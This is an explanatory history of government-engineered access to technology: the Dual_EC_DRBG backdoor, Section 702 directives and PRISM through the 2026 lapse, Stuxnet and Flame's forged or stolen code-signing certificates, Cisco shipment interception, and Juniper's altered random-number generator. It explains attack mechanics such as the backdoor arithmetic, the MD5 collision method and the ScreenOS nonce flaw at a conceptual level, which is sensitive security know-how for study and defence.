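On September 5, 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published stories based on Snowden's files about Bullrun, the NSA's secret programme for defeating encryption. They also described the SIGINT Enabling project, whose budget request lists influencing standards among its aims. The files listed TLS, encrypted chat and encrypted internet calls among the targets. The Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. It also reported that the agency had written the standard and pushed it on ISO's members, an effort the agency privately called "a challenge in finesse".

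The leaked material is the strongest evidence that the NSA put the backdoor there on purpose, but it did not name the standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted at the time that it referred only to a NIST standard from 2006, which everybody took to be this one. Nobody has published the number d or a document that contains it.

### What an attack on real software would cost

A backdoor in an algorithm may be useless in practice if products don't expose enough output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested this on four software libraries. They didn't know the NSA's d, if there is one, so they replaced the standard points with points whose d they had chosen, recorded ordinary TLS connections and tried to decrypt them. The table gives their worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors.

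| Library | Dual_EC_DRBG the default? | Time to break one connection |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 63 minutes, or 183 from a single handshake |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | No | From about 1 second to 83 minutes or much longer |

Most of these attacks would use less than a dollar's worth of electricity, and they work on traffic recorded years earlier. The time needed to attack OpenSSL varies because it mixes in the current time and other values that the attacker may have to guess. But the backdoor may have had few targets among ordinary websites. The certified OpenSSL module had a bug that shut the generator down as soon as it started, which suggests that nobody had successfully used it. When the team scanned the internet for a marker that BSAFE for Java leaves in its connections, it found the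 marker on only 386 of 8 million web servers.

The large gap between the two BSAFE libraries comes from how many consecutive random bytes a TLS server reveals. A server normally reveals 28, two fewer than a full block of output, so an attacker has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. The C library happens to reveal more. A proposal called Extended Random would have had the same effect everywhere, cutting the attacker's work by a factor of about 65,000. Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, an outside contractor, proposed it in 2008 at the Defense Department's request, on the grounds that the public random numbers should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues find no basis for this, because 28 bytes are already far more than enough to avoid repeats.

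Extended Random was one of four similar proposals made between 2006 and 2010, none of which the internet's standards body adopted. Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in BSAFE, switched off. Green reports in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that engineers later found it switched on in ordinary Canon printers, which use BSAFE and could not handle a new version of TLS. He also reports that the NSA did not tell Rescorla its motives. Extended Random does no harm with a sound random-number generator, and the NSA may have believed that it made TLS safer. But it is hard to see why RSA would put an unadopted extension with no clear benefit into a commercial product unless a customer had asked for it.

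### Did the NSA hold the key?

The mathematics proves that whoever chose P and Q could have kept d. The NSA's choice of the points is well documented, but the claim that it kept d and meant to use it is an inference.

The NSA's defenders have offered several innocent explanations. Richard George, a former technical director on the agency's defensive side, said in 2014 that it wanted the algorithm in the standard only for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, later called the agency's failure to drop the algorithm after the warnings "regrettable" and cited the cost to the Defense Department of deploying a replacement. There was also a reasonable case for including one generator based on a hard mathematical problem, although nobody supplied the security proof that would have justified its slowness. The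 NSA had strengthened public standards before, including the Data Encryption Standard, where it improved the internal tables but also pushed for a shorter key. And in 2006 the Defense Department recommended against a secrecy order on Certicom's patent application. That would be odd if the department wanted to hide the backdoor, though an order would have told Certicom that it had found something important.

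These explanations account for the algorithm's existence better than for the way the NSA protected its own points. The agency could have kept using them in its own devices while NIST recommended neutral ones to everyone else. George's expectation that nobody else would use the algorithm is also hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA. He challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and said that no one had done so, but Checkoway and colleagues had published such a demonstration a month earlier.

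Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the episode for NIST's advisers, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor (NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2014). Heninger is more cautious and says there is still no way to prove it. Felten's judgement seems right to the extent that a series of decisions, each with a possible excuse, all favoured the holder of d.

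If he is right, this fit the idea of "nobody but us" much better than Crypto AG's machines did, because an outsider who fully understood the algorithm would still need d. Felten nonetheless argued that it made users less safe from criminals and other governments. Someone could steal d, and anyone able to alter a product could substitute their own points, as intruders did in Juniper's network equipment in 2012.

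### The withdrawal

NIST told users to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the September 2013 stories. In April 2014 it decided to remove the algorithm from the standard, a decision Wertheimer later said the NSA supported. According to Heninger, NIST took it off the list of approved generators in 2015.

Felten found that NIST had acted in good faith but had nobody on its staff with expertise in elliptic curves, so it deferred to the NSA. One NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. NIST has since committed to naming the NSA as an author wherever it contributes, answering every public comment openly and hiring more cryptographers. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, thought such procedures might help but were mostly not enough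 to prevent another case. He considered it more important to have independent expertise, a different relationship with the NSA, and a staff that expects well-funded attackers to work from inside the standards committees.

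## Compelled access to US internet companies, 2007 to 2026

While the NSA was promoting its random-number generator, it also had a simpler way to read foreigners' messages. Millions of people outside the United States kept their email with American companies that could read it, and the US government could order those companies to hand it over.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made it slow to collect messages inside the United States. An agency had to show a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. The agency did not need the court's approval to intercept a foreigner's messages abroad, but by the 2000s many of those messages were stored on servers in the United States.

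After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration collected some international communications without seeking orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), and the practice became public in 2005. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that in January 2007 the FISC let the government choose its own targets within set limits, but in May it insisted on approving each one. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the Attorney General authorise collection against people abroad for up to a year without separate court orders. The law expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with Section 702.

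### Yahoo's challenge, 2007 to 2008

The government served Yahoo with directives, which are orders requiring a provider to assist with surveillance, under the Protect America Act. Yahoo refused to comply, and in November 2007 the government asked the FISC to compel it. Yahoo argued that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. US courts generally hold that foreigners abroad have no Fourth Amendment rights, so Yahoo had to base its case on the Americans whose messages the government would collect, and winning might have done little for its foreign customers outside the US.

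The FISC ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. When Yahoo still refused to comply, the government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, the company would have owed about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May. In August a higher court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, upheld the order. The court found that this kind of surveillance needs no warrant and that the government's safeguards made it reasonable. Yahoo had to argue its case without seeing some of those safeguards, which the government had shown only to the judges.

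The court published a censored ruling in January 2009 without naming the company. The public learned of the threatened fines only in September 2014, after the government declassified about 1,500 pages of the case. Yahoo resisted harder than any other internet company is known to have done at the time, which delayed the government's access to Yahoo customers' data by a few months without the customers' knowledge.

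### From a yearly certification to one mailbox

Suppose an official at Indonesia's energy ministry has an email account with an American company, and the NSA wants to know about the ministry's plans.

The process starts with certifications that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign each year, describing the kinds of intelligence the agencies may collect. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, lists four: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The official would fall under the first, though the certification does not name her.

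The two officers submit the certifications to the FISC with three sets of rules: how agencies choose targets, how they search what they have collected, and how they store and share it. The court decides whether the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment and reviews how well the agencies have followed them, but it does not review individual targets. It sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025 it rejected the first application on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules ignored a stricter standard for information about Americans, which does not protect foreigners abroad. It approved a corrected version in April.

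Next the Attorney General and the Director send the email company a directive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes one that required a company to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary". A company can challenge a directive in the FISC, but otherwise it must comply and keep the matter secret. The government pays its costs, and the law protects it from lawsuits. One directive can cover many people's accounts. The courts have not publicly settled whether "assistance" could include redesigning a product.

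An NSA analyst can now "task" the official's email address, which means putting it on the collection list. The agencies call an email address or phone number used this way a selector. The analyst must explain in writing why the user appears to be a foreigner outside the United States and why the account is likely to contain intelligence of a certified kind. The analyst need not suspect her of a crime or of spying. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, and a ministry's plans for gas exports could easily qualify. A 2022 executive order also requires the collection to be necessary and proportionate and to serve one of twelve listed objectives. Justice Department lawyers check the NSA's targeting decisions afterwards and report mistakes to the court, including those about foreigners, according to the *Annual Statistical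 Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

The NSA passes the address to the company through the FBI. The company copies the messages to and from the account and delivers them to the government. The NSA called this programme PRISM. Collection can continue until an analyst removes the address from the list, as the analyst must do if, for instance, the official travels to the United States.

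NSA and CIA analysts can then search her mail. The FBI can search only data from targets relevant to its own open national security investigations, about 3 percent of all targets in 2025. The agencies get both sides of her correspondence, including messages from a cousin in Surabaya or a professor in Ohio whom nobody targeted. Special rules limit what they can do with the professor's identity. Nobody tells the official about the collection or the searches.

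PRISM compels companies to hand over data and does not depend on a sabotaged product. It therefore leaves no planted flaw for a criminal or another government to find, as Crypto AG's machines did. For the same reason, the official could not find out whether the NSA was reading her mail by inspecting the software.

A user can limit what a directive yields by choosing a service with end-to-end encryption. Only the sender and receiver have the keys, so the company has no readable messages to deliver. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the company may still hold account details and connection records, and infers that the government could also demand cloud backups if the provider holds the keys to them.

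### Collection from the network backbone

In what the agencies call "upstream" collection, the government also uses Section 702 to compel help from the telephone and internet companies that run the network's main cables and switches. Equipment at the telecommunications company filters passing traffic, tries to discard purely domestic messages, and picks out those that contain a tasked selector. The official's email provider is not involved, so upstream collection can catch messages sent through foreign services if their route crosses the United States.

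In upstream collection, the NSA searches the traffic of people who are not targets to find the messages of those who are. For years it also collected messages that merely mentioned a selector. If two strangers discussed the Indonesian official and included her email address, the agency could collect their conversation. The NSA stopped this "abouts" collection in 2017, and Congress banned it in 2024. PCLOB's staff say, based on what the government has told them, that it has not resumed.

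The FISC wrote in 2011 that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91 percent of them directly from providers and the rest through Upstream.

### The claim of direct access

In June 2013, the Washington Post and the Guardian revealed PRISM and reported that the NSA had direct access to the servers of nine companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. The claim came from a leaked NSA slide that described "collection directly from the servers" of the companies. Many readers took this to mean that an analyst could log in and browse any account.

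The companies denied it within hours. Apple said it had never heard of PRISM, which is plausible because the name was internal to a secret programme. Google and Facebook said they gave no government direct access to their servers. Google later explained that it usually delivered data by secure file transfer or by hand.

Official reviews supported the companies' account of how the collection worked. In 2014 the oversight board reported that the government sends a selector to the provider, which must then hand over the communications to and from it. Its 2023 review gave a similar account, which Fortune (2023) summed up as "forcing a provider like Google to hand over someone's communications". The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties group that opposes the programme, also told the board that the government identifies the accounts it wants and orders the provider to disclose their contents. As a critic,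 the ACLU would have had reason to allege open access to the servers if it had good evidence. The slide's wording was probably meant to distinguish data that came from companies' servers from data that the NSA took off cables, since the same slide also described upstream collection.

The denials still left customers thinking their data was safer than it was. The companies could not lawfully describe the directives they had received, and a company could truthfully deny giving the NSA direct access while handing over data from thousands of accounts. The denials also covered only what the companies knew. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad without the companies' knowledge. That operation was outside Section 702 and FISC supervision. A foreigner who leaves American providers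 to escape directives may therefore put their data where the NSA has to intercept it itself but needs no court's approval.

### How many people the government targets

ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. The first published estimate, for 2013, was 89,138. By comparison, the government targeted about 606 people and groups in 2025 under the parts of the surveillance act that require an individual order based on probable cause.

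PCLOB is right that this is not bulk collection, because an analyst has to pick each target. But the number of targets is a poor guide to the number of people affected. A target can be an organisation and can use several selectors, and everyone who writes to a target also loses some privacy. The government does not publish a count of those people.

The agencies use what they collect. According to PCLOB, 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. The board's staff also credit the programme with helping to stop an attack on a concert in Europe. Such figures come from the agencies that want to keep the power, though a programme of this size would be hard to explain if it produced little. For a foreign ministry, evidence that the programme is useful is also a reason for concern, because it suggests that the United States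 is unlikely to leave the power unused.

### Which companies must help

The government can issue a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". The original definition covered telecommunications carriers, email and messaging services, companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and other communication services with access to messages. A company that runs an AI model for public use probably fits the third category.

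In 2022 a company whose name is still secret persuaded the FISC that it was none of these, and the court of review agreed in 2023. This is a rare public example of a company defeating a directive. The dispute concerned a data centre, according to NCJA's summary of a New York Times report.

Congress responded in April 2024, when it renewed Section 702 for two years. It extended the law to "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or may do so. It exempted businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Read literally, the new text could cover a landlord or a repair firm with access to an office's computers. In the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" to fill a gap left by the court rulings.

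The Justice Department promised Congress in writing that it would use the new category only for the type of company at issue in the case, and that it would report any use every six months. In a May 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, civil liberties groups asked the government to reveal the type of company, arguing that the definition would otherwise remain dangerously broad. The department has told PCLOB that it is keeping its promise, and there is no public evidence that it has not. But Congress did not write the promise into the law, so a later Attorney General could withdraw it.

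### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. It postponed the latest one from April 20 to June 12, 2026, but then failed to agree on another extension. The House voted one down on June 11 (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). Matt Sledge of the Intercept attributes the collapse of Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead ODNI temporarily (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

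The statute lapsed at the end of the next day, but collection continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and their aides say the FISC approved new one-year certifications in March 2026, but the order is still secret. Sledge gives the last day of collection as March 17, 2027, which the Brennan Center also calculated.

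Providers therefore still have to comply, and they keep their protection from lawsuits. They can challenge a directive, but the FISC can order them to obey and hold them in contempt if they don't. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, warned before the lapse that the arrangement was "not a certainty" and would lead to litigation, according to News From The States. The Yahoo case makes a challenge based on the lapse less likely to succeed, because the Protect America Act expired while that case was under way and the FISC ruled that Yahoo's directives remained in force under similar wording.

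If Congress does not act before the certifications expire, the government will generally have to seek a separate FISC order for each target whose messages it wants to collect inside the United States. The Indonesian official's messages might then be safer from collection through her email provider, although she could still qualify as a target because she is an officer of a foreign government. In June, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order.

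Supporters of the programme hope to renew it sooner. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the law, expects the next Congress to demand larger changes. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported no decision as of December 4.

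Critics mainly want officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for an American's communications. More than 25 civil society groups asked for this requirement in a letter on November 12. It would not apply to the Indonesian official, whose mail the government could still collect without an individual court order and search under her name.

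## Stuxnet, Flame and the abuse of software trust, 2007 to 2014

The malicious programs Stuxnet and Flame carried the digital signatures of technology companies that had not agreed to their use, whereas companies that receive Section 702 directives at least know about them. Stuxnet, which researchers found in 2010, sabotaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. Flame, which they found in 2012, spied on computers in the Middle East. Most analysts attribute both to the United States and Israel.

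### Code signing and automatic updates

Few users can inspect the software they install, so their computers check who made it. In code signing, the developer runs a file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. The developer then signs the hash with a private key. The user's computer calculates the hash again and uses the developer's public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed the file, the check fails.

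The computer also has to check whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular company. A certificate authority signs it, a higher authority may sign that authority's certificate, and the chain ends at a "root" authority whose key comes with the operating system. Automatic updates rely on the same chain. Reavey (2012) explained in Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* that Windows trusted an update package as long as it was signed with a Microsoft certificate.

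A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. Stuxnet's makers signed their malware with other companies' keys, and Flame's makers tricked Microsoft into signing a certificate for their own key.

### Stuxnet's drivers

Stuxnet was written to attack the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where small industrial computers made by Siemens controlled the centrifuges. Technicians usually program such controllers from Windows computers with no internet connection. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the worm could reach these computers on USB drives, and it exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. When it found a computer with the right Siemens software, it changed the code on the controllers and hid the change from anyone who inspected it. Later versions made the centrifuges spin too fast and then almost stop.

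The worm also installed drivers, which run deep inside Windows and attract suspicion if nobody has signed them. Symantec's earliest sample, from June 2009, had no signed driver. On January 25, 2010, the attackers signed one with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. A Belarusian security firm reported the worm in June, and the certificate authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16, almost six months after the attackers signed the driver. The next day, the security firm ESET found another Stuxnet driver, signed with the key of a second Taiwanese company, JMicron. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate five days later.

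Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got the keys. *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary* relays an ESET researcher's observation that both companies had offices in the same place, and Symantec thought someone might have entered the premises and stolen the keys. Malware on an employee's computer could also have stolen them.

Stuxnet spread much further than its makers needed. By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and had seen connections from more than 155 countries. The count leaves out machines that could not reach the worm's control servers. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, and concluded that the worm had escaped through their dealings with partners. Most of the infected computers were in no danger of physical damage, because Stuxnet attacked only when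 it found one specific industrial set-up. But every copy gave outsiders a chance to study the worm. In 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code* reported that a researcher had published reconstructed code on GitHub.

### The damage at Natanz

In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It relied on international inspectors' reports, which indicated that Iran had taken about that many out of service around the start of 2010. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay to Iran's programme at 18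 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical.

The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period of the attacks. Iran's centrifuges also often broke down without sabotage. A plant can lose a tenth of its machines and still produce more by running the others better, so the growth in capacity is compatible with the reported damage. A loss of about 1,000 centrifuges is plausible. The claim of a delay of up to two years is weaker, because it came from anonymous officials on the side that ran the operation.

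### Flame's false update

The Russian security firm Kaspersky found Flame in May 2012 while looking for another piece of malware at the request of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to Kaspersky's *The Flame*. Flame could record keystrokes, Skype calls, screens and microphone audio. Most of the infected computers were in Iran, and the BBC's *Flame* reported that the attackers were especially interested in technical drawings.

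Kaspersky was puzzled that Flame could infect Windows 7 computers that had every security patch. Kaspersky's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* explains how. A computer infected with Flame offered to handle web traffic for others on its network. When one of them contacted Windows Update, the infected computer intercepted the request and sent back a fake update, described as software for displaying "gadgets" on the desktop. The fake update downloaded Flame. Windows gave no warning because the chain of certificates behind the fake update's signature ended at Microsoft.

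The attackers obtained that certificate through a service that Microsoft ran for businesses whose staff used Windows remotely. Customers who activated a licence received a certificate to prove it. Microsoft (2012) admitted that customers could get one without access to its internal systems and, though nobody had intended this, use it to sign code as if it came from Microsoft. Versions of Windows before Vista accepted code signed this way, but Vista and later versions rejected it because the certificate contained a licensing field, marked as critical, that they did not recognise. Flame's makers therefore needed Microsoft's signature on a certificate without that field.

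They got it by exploiting MD5, a hash function from 1991 that the licensing service still used. An authority signs the hash of a certificate, so if two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, and finding two matching inputs by trial and error takes roughly 2^64 attempts. In 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found a much faster method, but their matching files could differ only in a random-looking stretch. In 2007 Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, and two colleagues removed this limit. Given any two beginnings of equal length, P and P′, their method finds filler C and C′ such that

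MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

for every ending S, where ‖ means that one part follows another. P can then be the start of a harmless certificate and P′ the start of a dangerous one.

Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how the attackers used such a collision. They requested an ordinary licence certificate, and Microsoft's signature on it was also valid for their forged certificate. The forgery enclosed the unwanted licensing field in an obsolete field, where Windows ignored it. The attackers also had to predict the serial number and dates on the genuine certificate, which the issuing service made easy to guess.

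Cryptographers had warned of this kind of attack. In 2008, Stevens and others exploited weaknesses in MD5 to forge a certificate authority's credentials. Microsoft then barred certificate authorities in its root programme from signing with MD5 from January 2009, but overlooked its own licensing service, which still used MD5. Flame's forged certificate dates from February 2010.

### How much skill the forgery took

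In June 2012, Stevens examined Flame at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. He found an unpublished form of the attack and said its design "required world-class cryptanalysis". This suggested that it was the work of an agency with knowledge that academics did not have.

Fillinger and Stevens (2015) tempered that verdict in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, which reconstructed much of the method from the one surviving certificate. Their closest match needed about 2^49.3 MD5 computations per collision, or roughly 40,000 hours on one processor core. About 560 cores would allow an attempt every three days, which they considered within reach of an academic group. The method Stevens had helped publish needed about 2^44.55 computations, some 27 times fewer. Fillinger and Stevens saw considerable expertise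 in Flame but "no indications at all of superior techniques".

So Flame's makers could not reasonably believe that "nobody but us" could use this weakness. Stevens had released the program for his own attack in June 2009, and he pointed out that any knowledgeable attacker could have used the same route since then. Against older versions of Windows, an attacker didn't even need a collision. If the NSA was one of Flame's makers, an agency responsible for protecting American government systems knew of a way to impersonate Microsoft and apparently left it open for more than two years.

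### What Microsoft changed

On June 3, 2012, six days after Kaspersky announced Flame, Microsoft released an emergency update that made Windows distrust three of the company's certificates. Microsoft also stopped the licensing service from issuing certificates that could sign code, then moved the service to a separate certificate chain that Windows computers do not trust. It strengthened the protection of Windows Update as well. In July, after a wider review, it withdrew trust from more of its certificate authorities because it had not stored them securely enough, although Microsoft's *Unauthorized Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2012) mentions no known misuse.

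Alexander Sotirov, who had worked with Stevens on the 2008 forgery, asked how anyone could trust Windows Update after real attackers had abused it, according to Computerwoche's *Flame's Windows Update hack wins Pwnie Award for epic ownage*. Microsoft distributed the fix through Windows Update and urged customers to turn on automatic installation. This was still good advice, because faking an update required both a false certificate and a position between the victim and Microsoft, while much less capable attackers can exploit a computer that isn't updated.

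### Who made them, and an older program found in 2026

Kaspersky's *Back to Stuxnet* reports that the 2009 version of Stuxnet contained a module built on Flame's platform, including an exploit for a Windows flaw that was unknown at the time. Kaspersky inferred that two separate teams had shared source code, which outsiders would not normally have. Evidence about who made one program is therefore relevant to who made the other, but the code does not identify a government.

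That identification comes mainly from the press. The New York Times reported on June 1, 2012, that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet in an operation called Olympic Games. On June 19, according to a Harvard summary, the Washington Post reported that the NSA, the CIA and Israel's military had made Flame under the same programme. Both newspapers relied on unnamed officials, and neither government has formally accepted responsibility. The attribution is still strong because the reports fit the shared code, the choice of targets and the cost of the work.

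In April 2026, SentinelOne's *fast16* described a sabotage program from 2005 that altered the results of engineering software. It changed the software's code as the computer read it from disk, so the vendor's product could be sound. It also spread to other computers in the same facility, where a scientist might have repeated a calculation to check it. SentinelOne could not say exactly what the attackers wanted to spoil, but Symantec's later *Fast16* found that the program interfered with simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, a step in designing a nuclear weapon. The program contained rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests the attackers kept up with their victims' updates for years. SentinelOne dates it at least five years before Stuxnet and Symantec about two, apparently because Symantec counts from Stuxnet's earliest activity, around 2007, rather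 than its discovery.

The evidence that fast16 is American is an NSA file leaked in 2017 by a group called the Shadow Brokers. The file contained instructions for the agency's operators on how to react to other parties' software on a target's computer. The instruction for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges the program probably American and used against Iran. The note is consistent with that view, but the NSA might have given the same instruction for an ally's program. The Chinese security firm Antiy, in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, treats the disclosure itself as a show of strength.

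### Cisco's parcels

An agency can also tamper with a product between the factory and the buyer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA newsletter from June 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. It describes staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, installing "beacon" implants, resealing the packages and sending them on, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014). A photograph shows the staff with a box from Cisco, the American network equipment maker. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a fuller version, in which one implant made contact only after several months and then let the NSA explore the network around it.

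Cisco told TechRadar that any such interception had happened "without Cisco's knowledge or permission" (*If the US government tapped Cisco routers*). It reviewed the newsletter and, according to its *Customer Recommendations*, found no specific product, technique or new vulnerability in it, so it had nothing to repair. In a letter of May 15, its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, "We simply cannot operate this way" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2014). By March 2015 Cisco was sending some equipment to false addresses so that an interceptor could not tell which box was meant for a target, a tactic that can work only while the agency chooses parcels by their labels.

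None of these operations needed the vendor's consent, or a legal order that the vendor could have fought. They depended on an agency getting access to a company's keys, certificates or parcels. A law that stopped Washington from compelling Cisco or Microsoft would not have prevented them, and Realtek and JMicron were not American companies. Someone could also tamper with a downloaded AI model without the vendor's consent, by altering the files on their way to the user. A vendor's honesty matters more once somebody has found the tampering. Microsoft revoked its own certificates within a week of Flame's exposure, whereas Crypto AG kept selling rigged machines after customers had found flaws in them.

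## Juniper and the reuse of planted access by rivals, 2004 to 2026

Juniper Networks sold its NetScreen firewalls to banks, telephone companies and US military agencies. Besides blocking unwanted traffic, the firewalls ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt data sent over the internet, for example between two offices of the same company. In 2008 Juniper added the NSA's suspect random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to NetScreen's software. In 2012 intruders changed one number in the generator, and for the next three years they could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

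The intruders took over an American-designed weakness without needing to learn anyone's secret number, so the case directly tests the "nobody but us" assumption.

### Five changes in one release

The best technical account is *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), in which Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed the history from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the operating system of the NetScreen devices. Up to version 6.1, ScreenOS took its random numbers from an established generator called X9.31. Juniper released version 6.2 in October 2008 with five relevant changes.

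| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of seeds for X9.31 | Unpredictable data from the device | Dual_EC_DRBG |
| How often X9.31 gets a new seed | Every 10,000 calls | Every call |
| Loop counter and output memory | Separate for each routine | Shared between routines |
| Random number sent at the start of a connection | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| When the device makes that number | When it needs it | In advance |

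Anyone who knows the secret number d that links Dual_EC_DRBG's two public points, P and Q, can predict its output after seeing about 30 bytes. Juniper appeared to have two protections against this. It had replaced the NSA's Q with its own, and it used the algorithm only to feed X9.31, which would have hidden those bytes from an eavesdropper.

But X9.31 never ran. It produces 8 bytes at a time, so the software was meant to call it in a loop, adding 8 to a counter each time and stopping once the counter reached 32. Just before the loop, another routine fetched a new seed from Dual_EC_DRBG, using the same counter and leaving it at 32, so the loop ended before its first pass. The routine also left Dual_EC_DRBG's raw output in memory where the rest of the software looked for finished random numbers. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this code but missed it until one of them, Willem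 Pinckaers, worked it out.

An eavesdropper could exploit this only if the device sent enough raw output over the network. When two VPN devices connect, each sends the other an unencrypted random number called a nonce. With a 20-byte nonce, an eavesdropper would have to guess the other 12 bytes of a 32-byte x-coordinate from 2^96 possibilities. The 32-byte nonce in version 6.2 contained a full 30-byte block of output, which cut the possibilities to the usual 65,536, and 2 bytes of the next block, which could be used to check guesses. Most VPN devices on the internet used 20-byte nonces, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from longer ones.

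The last change made it possible to break a connection without having seen any others. To agree on an encryption key, each device picks a secret random number and sends the other a value computed from it. An eavesdropper who learns either secret can work out the key. With Dual_EC_DRBG's backdoor, an eavesdropper can use a nonce to calculate only the secrets that the device generates after it. When answering a connection, ScreenOS prepared its secret before its nonce, which should have protected that connection. But version 6.2 kept stocks of both and refilled the nonces first. A newly started device might use its first random output as the nonce and its fifth as the secret, and an eavesdropper could calculate the fifth from the first.

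The attack needed each of the first four changes, and as far as anyone outside Juniper knows, the company's own engineers made all of them. Because a rewrite always brings many changes at once, their arrival in the same release is weaker evidence of intent than it may seem. Sharing variables between routines is a common careless mistake, and keeping a stock of nonces makes connections faster, but the longer nonce is harder to explain.

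### A new Q and a hidden password

In 2012 someone with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q. They also changed the expected answer in a self-test, which would otherwise have failed. The altered code went out in official releases that August and September, so a customer who checked that the software came from Juniper would have found nothing wrong. Presumably the intruders had chosen the new Q so that they knew its d. If anyone had known the d for Juniper's original Q, they could no longer use it on updated devices.

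Nobody could have detected the change by testing the random numbers, because they looked as random as before to anyone without the new d. When Debian accidentally weakened its keys, by contrast, researchers could see the fault in the keys themselves.

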